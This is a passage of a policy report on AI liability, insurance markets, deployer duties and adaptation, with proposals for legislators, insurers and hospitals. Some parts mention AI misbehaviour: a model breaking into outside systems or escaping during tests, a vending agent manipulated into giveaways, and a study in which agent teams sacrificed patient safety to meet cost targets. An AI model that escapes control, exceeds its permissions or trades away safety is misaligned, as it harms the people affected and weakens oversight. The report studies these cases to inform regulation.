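Legislatures should make laboratories strictly liable when a model breaks into an outside computer system during training, testing or internal use. The victim can do little to prevent such an accident, and the rule would not keep any useful product off the market. The laboratory should pay triple damages if it fails to tell the system's owner within the 24-hour deadline proposed earlier.

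For products on sale, a defect-based rule like the EU's is better, because it lets the maker of a useful diagnostic tool avoid liability by designing it well. To help claimants prove causation, the law should require every company in the chain to preserve the relevant logs, instructions and model version once it learns of a serious injury. If a company can't produce them, the court should presume that its part of the system caused the harm. If three companies were 40, 35 and 25% likely to have caused a patient's injury, the patient would then have a case against any that had deleted its records.

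A laboratory should also have to prove each year that it could pay for the damage from a large accident, up to an amount set by law, from its own assets or through compulsory insurance. If it cannot, it should not be allowed to release a more capable model.

Any safe harbour should protect disclosure but leave the company liable for the harm. A company that reports a user to the police in good faith should be safe from a lawsuit by that user, and filing an incident report should not count as an admission of fault. Victims should still be able to prove the same facts with other evidence.

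The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT cases should schedule a first test trial for 2027, so that companies and families learn what the law requires while similar products are still in use. OpenAI is trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed, and parts of them may deserve privacy. But judges should not seal safety tests or staff warnings about a continuing danger to the public. If a company withholds such records despite a court order, the judge should tell jurors they may assume the records would hurt the company's case.

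## Insurers

If the law required every laboratory to insure itself against large accidents, victims would be more likely to receive compensation. The requirement would be less certain to reduce the number of victims, because that depends on whether insurers can change how their clients behave.

### Spreading losses and preventing them

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1% chance a year of a $10 million accident with an AI tool that suggests drug doses. On average, ten hospitals a year have one, at a total cost of $100 million. If all 1,000 buy insurance, each pays about $100,000 a year plus a share of the insurer's expenses, and none of them goes bankrupt, but there are still ten accidents a year on average.

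Insurance may increase the number of harmful errors. A hospital that would lose $10 million over a wrong dose has a strong reason to double-check unusual doses, but that reason is weaker if an insurer will cover the loss. Economists call this moral hazard.

Insurers have several ways to encourage hospitals to prevent dosing accidents. They can lower the premium for hospitals that double-check doses, or set a deductible so that each hospital pays the first $500,000 of any claim. They can require a built-in dose limit as a condition of cover, send inspectors to check that it is switched on, and refuse to pay if the hospital had switched it off. They can also refuse to insure a hospital that has too many accidents. These measures cost money or drive away customers, so an insurer will use them only if it expects to save more in claims.

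### Sixty billion dollars of cover

Compulsory insurance can also give a company a reason to prevent accidents whose damage it could never pay for. The company in the earlier liability calculation could pay at most $20 billion, so it refused a $200 million precaution that would have halved its 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion accident.

Suppose the law now makes this company buy $60 billion of cover. The insurer expects to pay out 1% of that, or $600 million, a year, so this is the fair premium. If the company takes the precaution, the chance of an accident falls to 0.5% and the fair premium to $300 million. The company saves $300 million by spending $200 million, so it takes the precaution.

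This works only if the cover is large enough. The precaution lowers the premium by 0.5% of the cover, which exceeds $200 million only when the cover exceeds $40 billion. (If victims could also claim the company's own $20 billion once the insurance ran out, the precaution would save it another $100 million a year. Cover of a little over $20 billion would then be enough.)

The insurer must also be able to see whether the company has taken the precaution. If it can't, it will charge $600 million either way, and the company will get no discount for spending the $200 million.

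Insurance without inspection can even make smaller accidents more likely. Suppose the company also faces a 4% chance each year of a $10 billion accident, and could halve that chance by spending $100 million a year. Without insurance it would spend the money, because it can afford the damages and would reduce them by an expected $200 million a year. If it were fully insured and the insurer couldn't tell whether it had reduced the risk, the spending would save it nothing. A deductible of more than $5 billion would restore the incentive to spend the money.

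### When insurance reduces harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurance does more good than harm. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance. He states in the paper that AIUC did not fund the research, but he has an obvious interest in the answer.

Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's loss prevention outweighs the moral hazard that coverage creates. That is impossible if the client was already taking the right amount of care. Trout therefore asks first how distorted a client's incentives were before it bought insurance, and then how much of that distortion insurers are likely to correct.

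He finds the worst distortions at the leading laboratories in catastrophes that harm people who are not customers. The laboratories race each other, and they spend too little on safety research because their rivals can use the results. One laboratory's disaster could also discredit the whole industry, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power, so each laboratory has a reason to let the others pay for prevention. He is less worried about companies being unable to pay claims, at least for Google or Microsoft, which could survive a $20 billion claim.

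Evidence from pollution insurance supports Trout's focus on catastrophes. In the studies he collects, insurance sometimes increased small, frequent releases of pollution, but it seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks.

He finds that insurers do most to prevent losses under fairly specific conditions:

- They have a few large clients. People in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than the rest.
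- They specialise in one industry. Mutuals, which are insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record.
- They face little competition. Otherwise a rival can poach a client after someone else has paid to make it safer.
- The law makes clear who is liable and does not let defendants escape by showing that they followed standard practice. Otherwise an insurer may get more for its money from lawyers than from engineers.
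- They cannot afford to wait for claims to teach them about the risk, because a single claim could ruin them.

Trout advises against a law that would make thousands of developers and deployers each carry perhaps $100 million of cover, mostly for small harms. Under such a law, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes if they could, and learn from claims as they came in. He would require only the few leading laboratories to buy insurance, and only against named catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Each laboratory would need about $2 billion or more of cover and could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

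Ordinary insurers would probably not sell policies much larger than $500 million for these risks, so Trout wants the laboratories to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to offer cover through a joint pool, though this cover would cost more. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) also favours a mutual, which would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research.

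A mutual might also avoid some of the antitrust risk that laboratories face when they make agreements with each other. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points to a federal law that shields insurers from much of antitrust law, as long as the mutual does not arbitrarily exclude companies.

The plan's weakness is that it provides too little cover. With $2 billion of cover, the company in the calculation would save only $10 million a year in premiums by taking the $200 million precaution. A mutual could make the precaution a condition of cover, but the laboratories that own it would be voting to spend $200 million each to save $10 million each a year. They would probably enforce cheap precautions well but not expensive ones. Buying far more cover is not an option, since Trout estimates that the most any company can buy from commercial insurers is about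 $20 billion.

### The record of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff expect insurers to do little to make most AI systems safer, because insurers did little to make computer networks safer. Most ransomware victims kept quiet, so insurers lacked data on how often attacks happened and what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods. A surge in claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise, and they doubled or tripled the premiums of many clients.

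Insurers could not tell which clients were careful. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed whether a safeguard was set up properly, and they based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security often got no discount. Insurers that wanted closer inspections risked losing clients to competitors that required only a questionnaire.

Insurers learned less than they should have even from claims. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff might use it in court. Keeping no record could reduce what the client owed, but it did not help prevent later attacks.

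AI may be harder still to model, because losses vary widely and the risk changes so fast that old claims are a poor guide to it. Gregory Allen gives examples in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 CSIS report. Losses from AI have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for a false discount promised by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. The broker Gallagher Re calculates that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen from over two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026.

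*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI website, credits cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at many companies. But companies filled out the questionnaires themselves, and insurers often had no good way to check the answers.

Trout replies more convincingly that cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and have agreed on a few safeguards that every client must have, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even a crude premium, based only on a laboratory's size and how widely it deploys its models, would rise as the laboratory did more, and so could slow a race. This is correct, but doing the same work more safely would not lower such a premium.

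He also argues that cyber insurers price their risks well. In 2017, the year of the costly NotPetya attack, they paid out only about a third of what they collected in premiums. That shows insurers can protect themselves, which they can do by excluding large losses, but it isn't evidence that they prevented any attacks. The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* from FDD, a national security think tank, describes a market with over $14 billion in premiums that still has gaps in cover and volatile prices.

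Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case when an insurer covers thousands of ordinary deployers, since it will probably assess most of them with a form. An insurer that covers five or six laboratories could afford to send engineers to assess them.

### The record of nuclear insurance

In the 1950s, American utilities were unwilling to run nuclear reactors without insurance, which insurers were unwilling to provide. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory, settled who would be liable, and had the government cover losses above the insured amount. Insurers then formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, whose nuclear engineers inspect each plant. The pool adds a surcharge to the premium if the results are poor. A mutual owned by the plants' operators covers some other nuclear risks.

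Nuclear insurers also judged the danger well, although they had almost no accidents to learn from. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A study commissioned by the government had estimated once in 20,000 years. The nuclear regulator looked back in 1992 and found that the insurers' figure was closer.

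Serious safety incidents at American plants have since fallen more than tenfold. Nobody can say how much insurers contributed, because a federal regulator inspects the same plants and can close them. The pool has also barely raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

CSIS doubts that nuclear insurance is a good model for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites, and an accident happens at one site. A fault in a popular AI model could cause losses on the same day at thousands of companies with no common regulator. This is a strong objection to insuring deployers in the same way, but a weaker one for an accident inside a laboratory, such as a model escaping during a test, because there are few laboratories and the authorities know where they are. Insurers can also attack a model cheaply to see how it fails, which they can't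 do by causing a meltdown in a reactor. But reactors run for decades, while laboratories replace their best models every few months, so an inspector's findings would go out of date much sooner.

### The market in 2026

Most business policies were written before companies used generative AI widely and don't mention it. They probably cover harm from AI even though insurers haven't charged for it, which insurers call silent cover. Many insurers now want to end it. CSIS reports that by September 2026 more than 60 American insurance groups had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, and that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed excluding any claim over the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a hospital could lose its cover for a lawsuit just because the patient's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

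Insurers that request permission to exclude AI risks may not go on to do so. AIG, for example, has said that it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears of AI being uninsurable would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since insurers are already paying some claims under existing policies.

CSIS also reproduces an insurance industry table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy. The policies exclude the risk in about 80% of the combinations. The gap in coverage is less serious than it sounds, because a company needs only one of its policies to cover a given loss, and an employment policy isn't expected to cover patents.

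Specialist insurers have started to fill the gaps. Munich Re will pay if an AI system's error rate exceeds an agreed level. Armilla AI covers up to $25 million per client for errors such as invented facts, and AIUC covers up to $50 million for clients certified under its own safety standard. These limits are adequate for many hospitals but far too low for an AI laboratory. Some products also exclude the companies that most need them. AXA XL's AI insurance covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

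The laboratories have little insurance compared with the claims against them. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks in October 2025, which is 0.3% of the cost of the $100 billion accident in the calculation. Anthropic paid its copyright settlement from its own funds.

Laboratories also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business contract caps its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the software firm behind a prescribing assistant paid OpenAI $200,000 a year and then lost a $5 million lawsuit to a patient over a wrong dose, it could recover at most $200,000 under that contract. The patient could still sue OpenAI directly because she never signed the contract.

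### What happens when insurers withdraw

CSIS warns that companies will treat uses of AI they can't insure as forbidden, which some people harmed by AI might welcome. But whether losing coverage restrains a company depends on how much it owns and who asks to see its insurance.

Suppose an AI tool saves a small clinic $100,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 million injury. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, more than the tool saves, so the clinic ought to stop using it. If the clinic's general policy covers AI without mentioning it, the clinic has no reason to stop. If the insurer excludes AI, the clinic can lose no more than it owns, say $5 million. Its expected loss is then only $50,000 a year, so it keeps using the tool, and an injured patient can collect at most a quarter of what she is owed. A hospital with $100 million would expect to lose the full $200,000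 a year, so it would stop using the tool.

Pricing AI cover works better than leaving AI unmentioned in a policy or excluding it. If the clinic had to buy cover for AI at the fair price of $200,000, it would stop using this tool, but it would keep one that saved it $300,000. Patients hurt by the better tool would receive full compensation.

Withdrawing insurance has stopped an activity only where someone required proof of cover. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers dropped terrorism cover or raised its price sharply, and large building projects stalled because banks would not lend without it. In 2012 the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance, which worked because nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships. In most places nobody asks an AI laboratory for proof of insurance before it releases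 a model, so the shortage of cover probably leaves victims unpaid without much reducing the risk.

### Four proposals from CSIS

CSIS wants to bring insurers back by giving them better information, with the government as a last resort.

One proposal would start with a national database of AI incidents at the standards institute NIST. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and in confidence, as pilots report near misses, and the law would require them to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want compulsory reporting, though they agree with little else in the proposal about insurance. Insurers could learn from the database which failures are common, but not much about a catastrophe that has never happened.

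State insurance regulators would form a working group with federal agencies. The group would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify which risks businesses can no longer insure, and set a deadline for insurers to say which policies cover AI. Lloyd's of London began imposing a similar duty for cyber risks in 2020. Without such a duty, companies may learn only from a court ruling that they aren't covered. This may have happened to Meta in February 2026, when a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of its insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

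CSIS proposes that the federal government prepare to pay the part of a catastrophic loss that private insurers can't. The proposal draws on a July 2026 report by AIUC, other insurance companies, and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Private insurance would cover the first $500 million or so, then a pool funded by the AI industry would pay up to tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. If six laboratories shared a $30 billion pool equally, the one that caused the accident would pay $5 billion and the other five would together pay $25 billion. This would give the laboratories good reason to watch each other, but the one at fault would avoid paying most of the pool's share.

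How the government charges for its share matters more. If it charges nothing, it creates moral hazard on a very large scale. FDD (2025) suggests that a similar scheme for cyberattacks could recover its costs, leaving almost nothing for taxpayers to pay. But charging only after a disaster rewards nobody for preventing one. Trout mentions a better option, in which the government charges risk-based premiums in advance. In the calculation, a laboratory could buy $2 billion of cover from a mutual and $58 billion from the government. The precaution would then lower its two premiums by $10 million and $290 million, a total saving of $300 million for a precaution that costs $200 million. The government can therefore supply the incentive that private insurers are too small to provide, as long as its inspectors can see the precaution.

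CSIS also proposes licensing private bodies to verify AI systems against measurable standards, so that insurers know what they are covering. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme that starts in July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that devised the idea, sponsored the CSIS report, which is a reason to read this part with some caution. A bill in Ohio would also make it much harder to sue over a system that has passed verification, which would lower premiums even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

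### What to ask of insurers and their regulators

From January 2028, every liability policy sold to a business should state whether it covers harm from AI, and up to what amount. If a policy omits this, the law should treat it as covering such harm up to its full limit, which would give insurers a strong reason to meet the deadline.

State regulators should reject any AI exclusion that an allegation alone can trigger, and approve only those limited to harm that AI actually caused. They should publish each approval with their reasons. Each approval should lapse after two years unless the insurer can show from its claims data that it still needs the exclusion.

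Insurers that sell AI cover should publish the discount for each precaution they recognise, and inspect a random tenth of their clients every year. They should also report the technical cause of each paid claim to the NIST database within 90 days, without the client's name. If a regulator finds that an insurer has hidden causes or given discounts to clients that never took the precaution, it should fine the insurer more than the insurer saved, and bar it from selling AI cover if it does so again.

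Congress should require each of the largest laboratories to carry at least $2 billion of catastrophe insurance from an insurer it does not own. For losses beyond that coverage, the laboratory should buy insurance from the government, at a premium that falls when federal inspectors confirm its precautions. A laboratory that lacks either policy should face the ban proposed earlier on releasing more capable models.

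The federal programme that backs terrorism insurance expires in 2027, so Congress will have to debate this kind of scheme anyway. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The Treasury should run this exercise every year, include at least one scenario in which a widely used model fails everywhere at once, and publish the total loss and the share that insurers could pay. Insurers that don't take part should lose access to federal support for their AI policies.

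## Organisations that put AI to use

An insurer can charge a hospital more for using an AI prescribing assistant carelessly, but the hospital decides whether to use one, for which patients, and who checks its suggestions. Laboratories can't make these decisions for the many thousands of organisations that deploy their models.

### What a deployer controls

A hospital that uses an AI assistant to suggest drug doses can limit it to common antibiotics and keep it away from children's chemotherapy. The hospital can also prevent the assistant from sending orders to the pharmacy, and it decides how much time staff have to check the suggestions. A pharmacist who must check 600 suggestions in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each, and will probably start approving them unread.

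Permissions matter most when an AI agent acts by itself. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran office vending machines. An improved version did fairly well in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A better model might have resisted the journalists, but a payment system that refused sales below cost and orders outside a fixed list of products would also have blocked the giveaway and the fish order.

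A clinic that buys a finished assistant can restrict its use, but it usually can't add a dose limit that the product lacks. The software firm that built the assistant can add one, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and connected the tools. EU law calls the firm a provider and the clinic a deployer.

A deployer can become a provider by changing what a system is for. Suppose a recruitment agency turns a general office assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, which the EU's AI Act treats as a high-risk use. Under an amendment adopted in June 2026, the agency takes on a provider's duties, and the original supplier must give it technical documents, a list of known failures and access for testing. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the supplier is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A supplier could therefore avoid having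 to help the agency by adding one sentence to its documentation, and the agency would still have a provider's duties.

### Europe's duties for deployers

Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to step in. They must monitor the system, stop using it if it becomes dangerous, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Public bodies, and companies that use AI to assess credit or price life and health insurance, must assess how the system could affect people's rights before using it.

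None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The rules also fit agents badly. Human oversight works best when a system makes one recommendation and waits for an answer, but developers build agents to carry on without waiting. For example, a recruitment agent might search for candidates, write to 200 of them and drop those who reply slowly before a manager sees a shortlist of ten. The manager can check those ten candidates, but not the people the agent never contacted.

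The Act also requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is. *Regulating AI Agents* objects that many of an agent's tasks have no single correct answer. An agent that allocates housing aid has to balance need, fairness and local policy, so a city that buys a "95% accurate" agent would not know what the figure means.

### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower one that drops the requirement for companies to assess a system's impact, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

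The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. From January 1, 2027, an organisation must tell people if AI will materially influence such a decision. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the AI's role within 30 days, let them correct false data and offer a human review. The reviewer must be trained, look at the primary evidence, have the power to overturn the decision and not simply default to the system's output. But organisations owe this review only on request and "to the extent commercially reasonable".

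The law concerns access to services more than their quality. A patient whose insurer used AI to refuse her treatment could ask for a review, but the patient who received ten times the correct dose probably could not, because nobody refused to treat her.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California's rules apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado's also cover tools that assist it. A Californian employer can avoid the rules by having a person who understands the system's output analyse each case and make the final decision. This review might improve decisions, or the person might have only seconds for each case.

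Colorado's law will be hard to enforce at first. It creates no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). xAI had also challenged the 2024 law in court, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in October. LawFuel reports that the suspension also covers the new law and lasts until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI can file that request up to 28 days after the state finishes its detailed rules. If the state finished them on December 31 and xAI used all 28 days, enforcement could not begin before mid-February.

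The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the phrase is undefined and asks for at least twelve months to comply. The complaint about timing is fair, since the final rules may appear only days before they apply, but it is a weaker reason to delay the basic notice, which a company can provide by posting a sign or a link.

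### Teams of agents

Many deployers now divide work among several AI agents, so they also have to decide which agent is responsible for safety. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that behaves well alone also behaves well in a team. It compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders who could not message each other. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The study covered five of Anthropic's Claude models, with about 30 runs of each arrangement per model.

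In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, brings the average to $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

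In the other task, the agents built a program to pick 50 news articles from 90, half of which were misinformation. The selection had to attract many views while keeping misinformation to 5%, which was again impossible.

Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The table shows the average change in safety, in percentage points, when the researchers altered the basic team. For sepsis, safety is the share of cases caught, and for news, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

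| Change to the basic team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with a single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Add a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Name one coder as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | +31.8 | +8.5 |

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often, because each kept to its own part. In the sepsis task, this diffusion of responsibility statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent. In the news task it accounted for only 16%, which could be chance. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not assign them at random, so even the 84% does not prove that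 diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

A group chat lets agents report a danger, but it does not determine who must deal with it. The safety lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file, regardless of who wrote it. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible did not reliably work. Similarly, if five firms could all carry out the same check, each may wait for another to do it.

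The chat raised Mythos Preview's sepsis score by 54 points but slightly lowered that of another model, Opus 4.6. A safety lead isn't enough alone, since it barely helped with the news task. There is better evidence for combining a lead with a written safety document, which seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more.

The study covers only one company's models, and two of its four authors work for that company. Its most useful result for deployers is that a model's gap on one task did not predict its gap on the other. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis and the smallest, three points, on news. A laboratory's tests of a single agent are therefore weak evidence of how a hospital's team will perform, so the hospital has to test the team itself.

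The hospital also sets the goals. If managers demand both 95% detection and an average cost of $1,000, they leave the number of missed patients up to the software. They should either raise the budget to at least $1,445 or openly accept a lower detection rate.

### Utah's staged permission

A deployer can also give an AI system more freedom gradually, as it proves reliable. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The software may choose only from a short list of creams and similar products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

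Suppose 1% of the prescriptions are wrong, each patient gets one, and the physician recognises every error. Among the first 100 patients there will be one error on average, and the physician will stop it. There is a 37% chance that no error appears in this group, so a clean first stage is weak evidence. Among the next 400 there will be about four errors, which the physician will find only after the patients have their prescriptions.

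If the service grows to 1,000 prescriptions a week, about ten patients a week will get a wrong one. If the physician checks 50 of the prescriptions at random each week, she will find one of those errors every two weeks on average. Sampling on that scale misses 95% of errors, so it protects few individual patients.

Weekly sampling is much better at detecting a sudden change. Suppose a bad update raises the error rate to 10%, and the company has agreed to stop whenever a sample contains three errors. It would stop within a week 89% of the time. At the usual error rate of 1%, it would stop by mistake about once in 72 weeks. But around 100 patients would have received wrong prescriptions in the first week after the update.

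Rare errors are the hardest to find. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients receives one, and after that the weekly sample would find one about every 20 weeks.

The physician can find more errors by choosing some cases deliberately. For example, doctors usually avoid prescribing certain acne creams during pregnancy. If 50 of the week's 1,000 patients might be pregnant and half of the ten errors occur among them, checking those 50 would find five errors, ten times as many as a random sample of the same size would find on average. The company would still need a random sample to notice problems that nobody expected.

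The number of patients alone is a poor reason to move to the next stage. In another Utah pilot, a company called Legion must show that its software agrees with physicians in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Software that differs from physicians 1% of the time would have an 89% chance of passing the first test, compared with only 3% for software that differs 4% of the time. A third pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and about 10% after that. Starting again with each class is sensible because software that handles blood-pressure pills well may still handle insulin badly.

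In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under such designs human review becomes occasional instead of continuous. The arithmetic supports this worry for drugs that can do serious harm. For acne creams, where most errors cause a rash or a wasted purchase, occasional review seems acceptable if the physician always checks the riskiest patients.

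### Two school districts that said no

The two largest American school districts announced in September 2026 that they would stop students from using generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026).

Staged permission works only if a reviewer can recognise an error soon after it happens. A physician can tell from a patient's record that a cream was the wrong choice, but a teacher reading a good essay can't tell whether the student has learned less by using AI, and may not find out for years. That is a reason for schools to be more cautious than Utah, even though the worst outcome in a school is less dramatic than an overdose.

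The research is too thin to settle the matter. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026). Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A complete ban prevents the better use along with the worse one, at least at school, and produces no evidence about when to lift it. The districts could let 20 randomly chosen schools use a tutoring program that won't write essays, and compare their results with those of 20 similar schools after a year.

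### Knowledge and bargaining power

Many deployers will object that they are poorly placed to limit harms. A clinic does not know how the laboratory trained the model, cannot inspect the model and has no influence over the contract. If it pays $200,000 a year to a supplier with $20 billion in annual revenue, it provides 0.001% of that revenue.

The objection is right about the model but less so about the clinic's own work. A hospital can test the assistant on 3,000 old prescriptions for which its pharmacists know the right dose. If the hospital finds no dangerous suggestions, it can be about 95% confident that the assistant would make them in fewer than one in 1,000 similar cases. The hospital can run this test without the laboratory's secrets, but it has to repeat the test after each update, so it needs to know when updates happen.

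Deployers can gain bargaining power by buying together, as many American hospitals already do with drugs and equipment. A thousand hospitals that each spend $200,000 would bring the same supplier $200 million, or 1% of its revenue, which is enough for a serious negotiation. They could also share the cost of testing. A $2 million evaluation that a small hospital could not afford alone would cost each of the thousand $2,000. But one bad update could then cause errors in a thousand hospitals on the same day, so a buying group should approve at least two assistants built on different models.

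Utah's contract with Nolla has terms that a buying group could copy. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and partners, 2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its service and bars it from using its terms of use to limit its legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla accepted these terms because it needed the state's permission. Hospitals that buy separately have no such leverage, so the law should guarantee them minimum terms. Colorado's law is a start. It requires developers to tell deployers about a system's known limits and important updates, but lets developers withhold trade secrets if they disclose that they have done so.

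### What deployers should do, and what they need from suppliers

From July 2027, every hospital that lets AI suggest or issue prescriptions should name one clinician who can switch the system off without asking anyone. The hospital should set an error limit for each stage of permission, and move the system back to the previous stage if it exceeds the limit or the supplier changes the model. Each quarter, the hospital should publish how many cases staff checked, how they chose them and how many errors they found. If it doesn't, the state health department should order it to have staff approve every case in advance.

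Any organisation that uses a team of AI agents for decisions about people's health, jobs or homes should give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system, and make one employee answerable for it. Before launch and after every update, the organisation should test the complete team on its own past cases and keep the results for three years. If someone is harmed and the organisation cannot produce test results, a court should presume that it was careless.

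Colorado's legislature should remove the words "to the extent commercially reasonable" from the right to human review, at least for decisions about jobs, housing and health care. Organisations should report how many decisions their reviewers considered and how many they overturned. If a company's reviewers uphold all of 1,000 contested decisions, the attorney general should have an outsider re-examine 50 of them and fine the company if the reviewers merely repeated the AI's answer.

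Deployers can't do this work without help from the laboratories and the firms that build on their models. A supplier should give 30 days' notice before it changes a model, except for urgent security repairs, and keep the old version available for another 90 days. It should also provide a current list of known failures, including failures in teams of agents, and the relevant logs within five days of a serious incident. Buying groups should write these terms into their contracts from 2027 and withhold a tenth of the annual fee each time a supplier breaks one. If a supplier refuses these terms, a hospital should not use the assistant for any decision that hospital staff cannot check.

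## Infrastructure providers and defenders of exposed systems

A hospital can manage its own AI tools well and still lose its patient records to an outside gang that uses AI. Protecting the hospital depends on the companies that supply the gang with things like computing power or a bank account, and on whoever maintains the software the gang attacks.

### Two ways to reduce harm

Most of the measures discussed so far change which AI capabilities exist or who has them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024, revised 2025), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues contrast these measures with adaptation, which reduces the damage from capabilities that have already spread. They expect adaptation to matter more over time because, as training gets cheaper, governments would have to supervise ever smaller developers. Restrictions also hinder honest users, such as a medical student whose model refuses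 to discuss viruses.

They divide adaptation into three kinds, all of which apply to the hospital case. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, as when a cloud company closes the gang's account or the police make prison likely. Defence makes an attempted attack fail, for example because someone has repaired the records program. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, through backups or a neighbouring hospital that can take the ambulances.

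To adapt, a society must repeatedly identify and assess risks, choose responses, and carry them out and measure whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. Societies took decades to adapt to the danger of smoking, even after it was widely understood. Open-weight models now reach the hacking ability of the best closed models within months.
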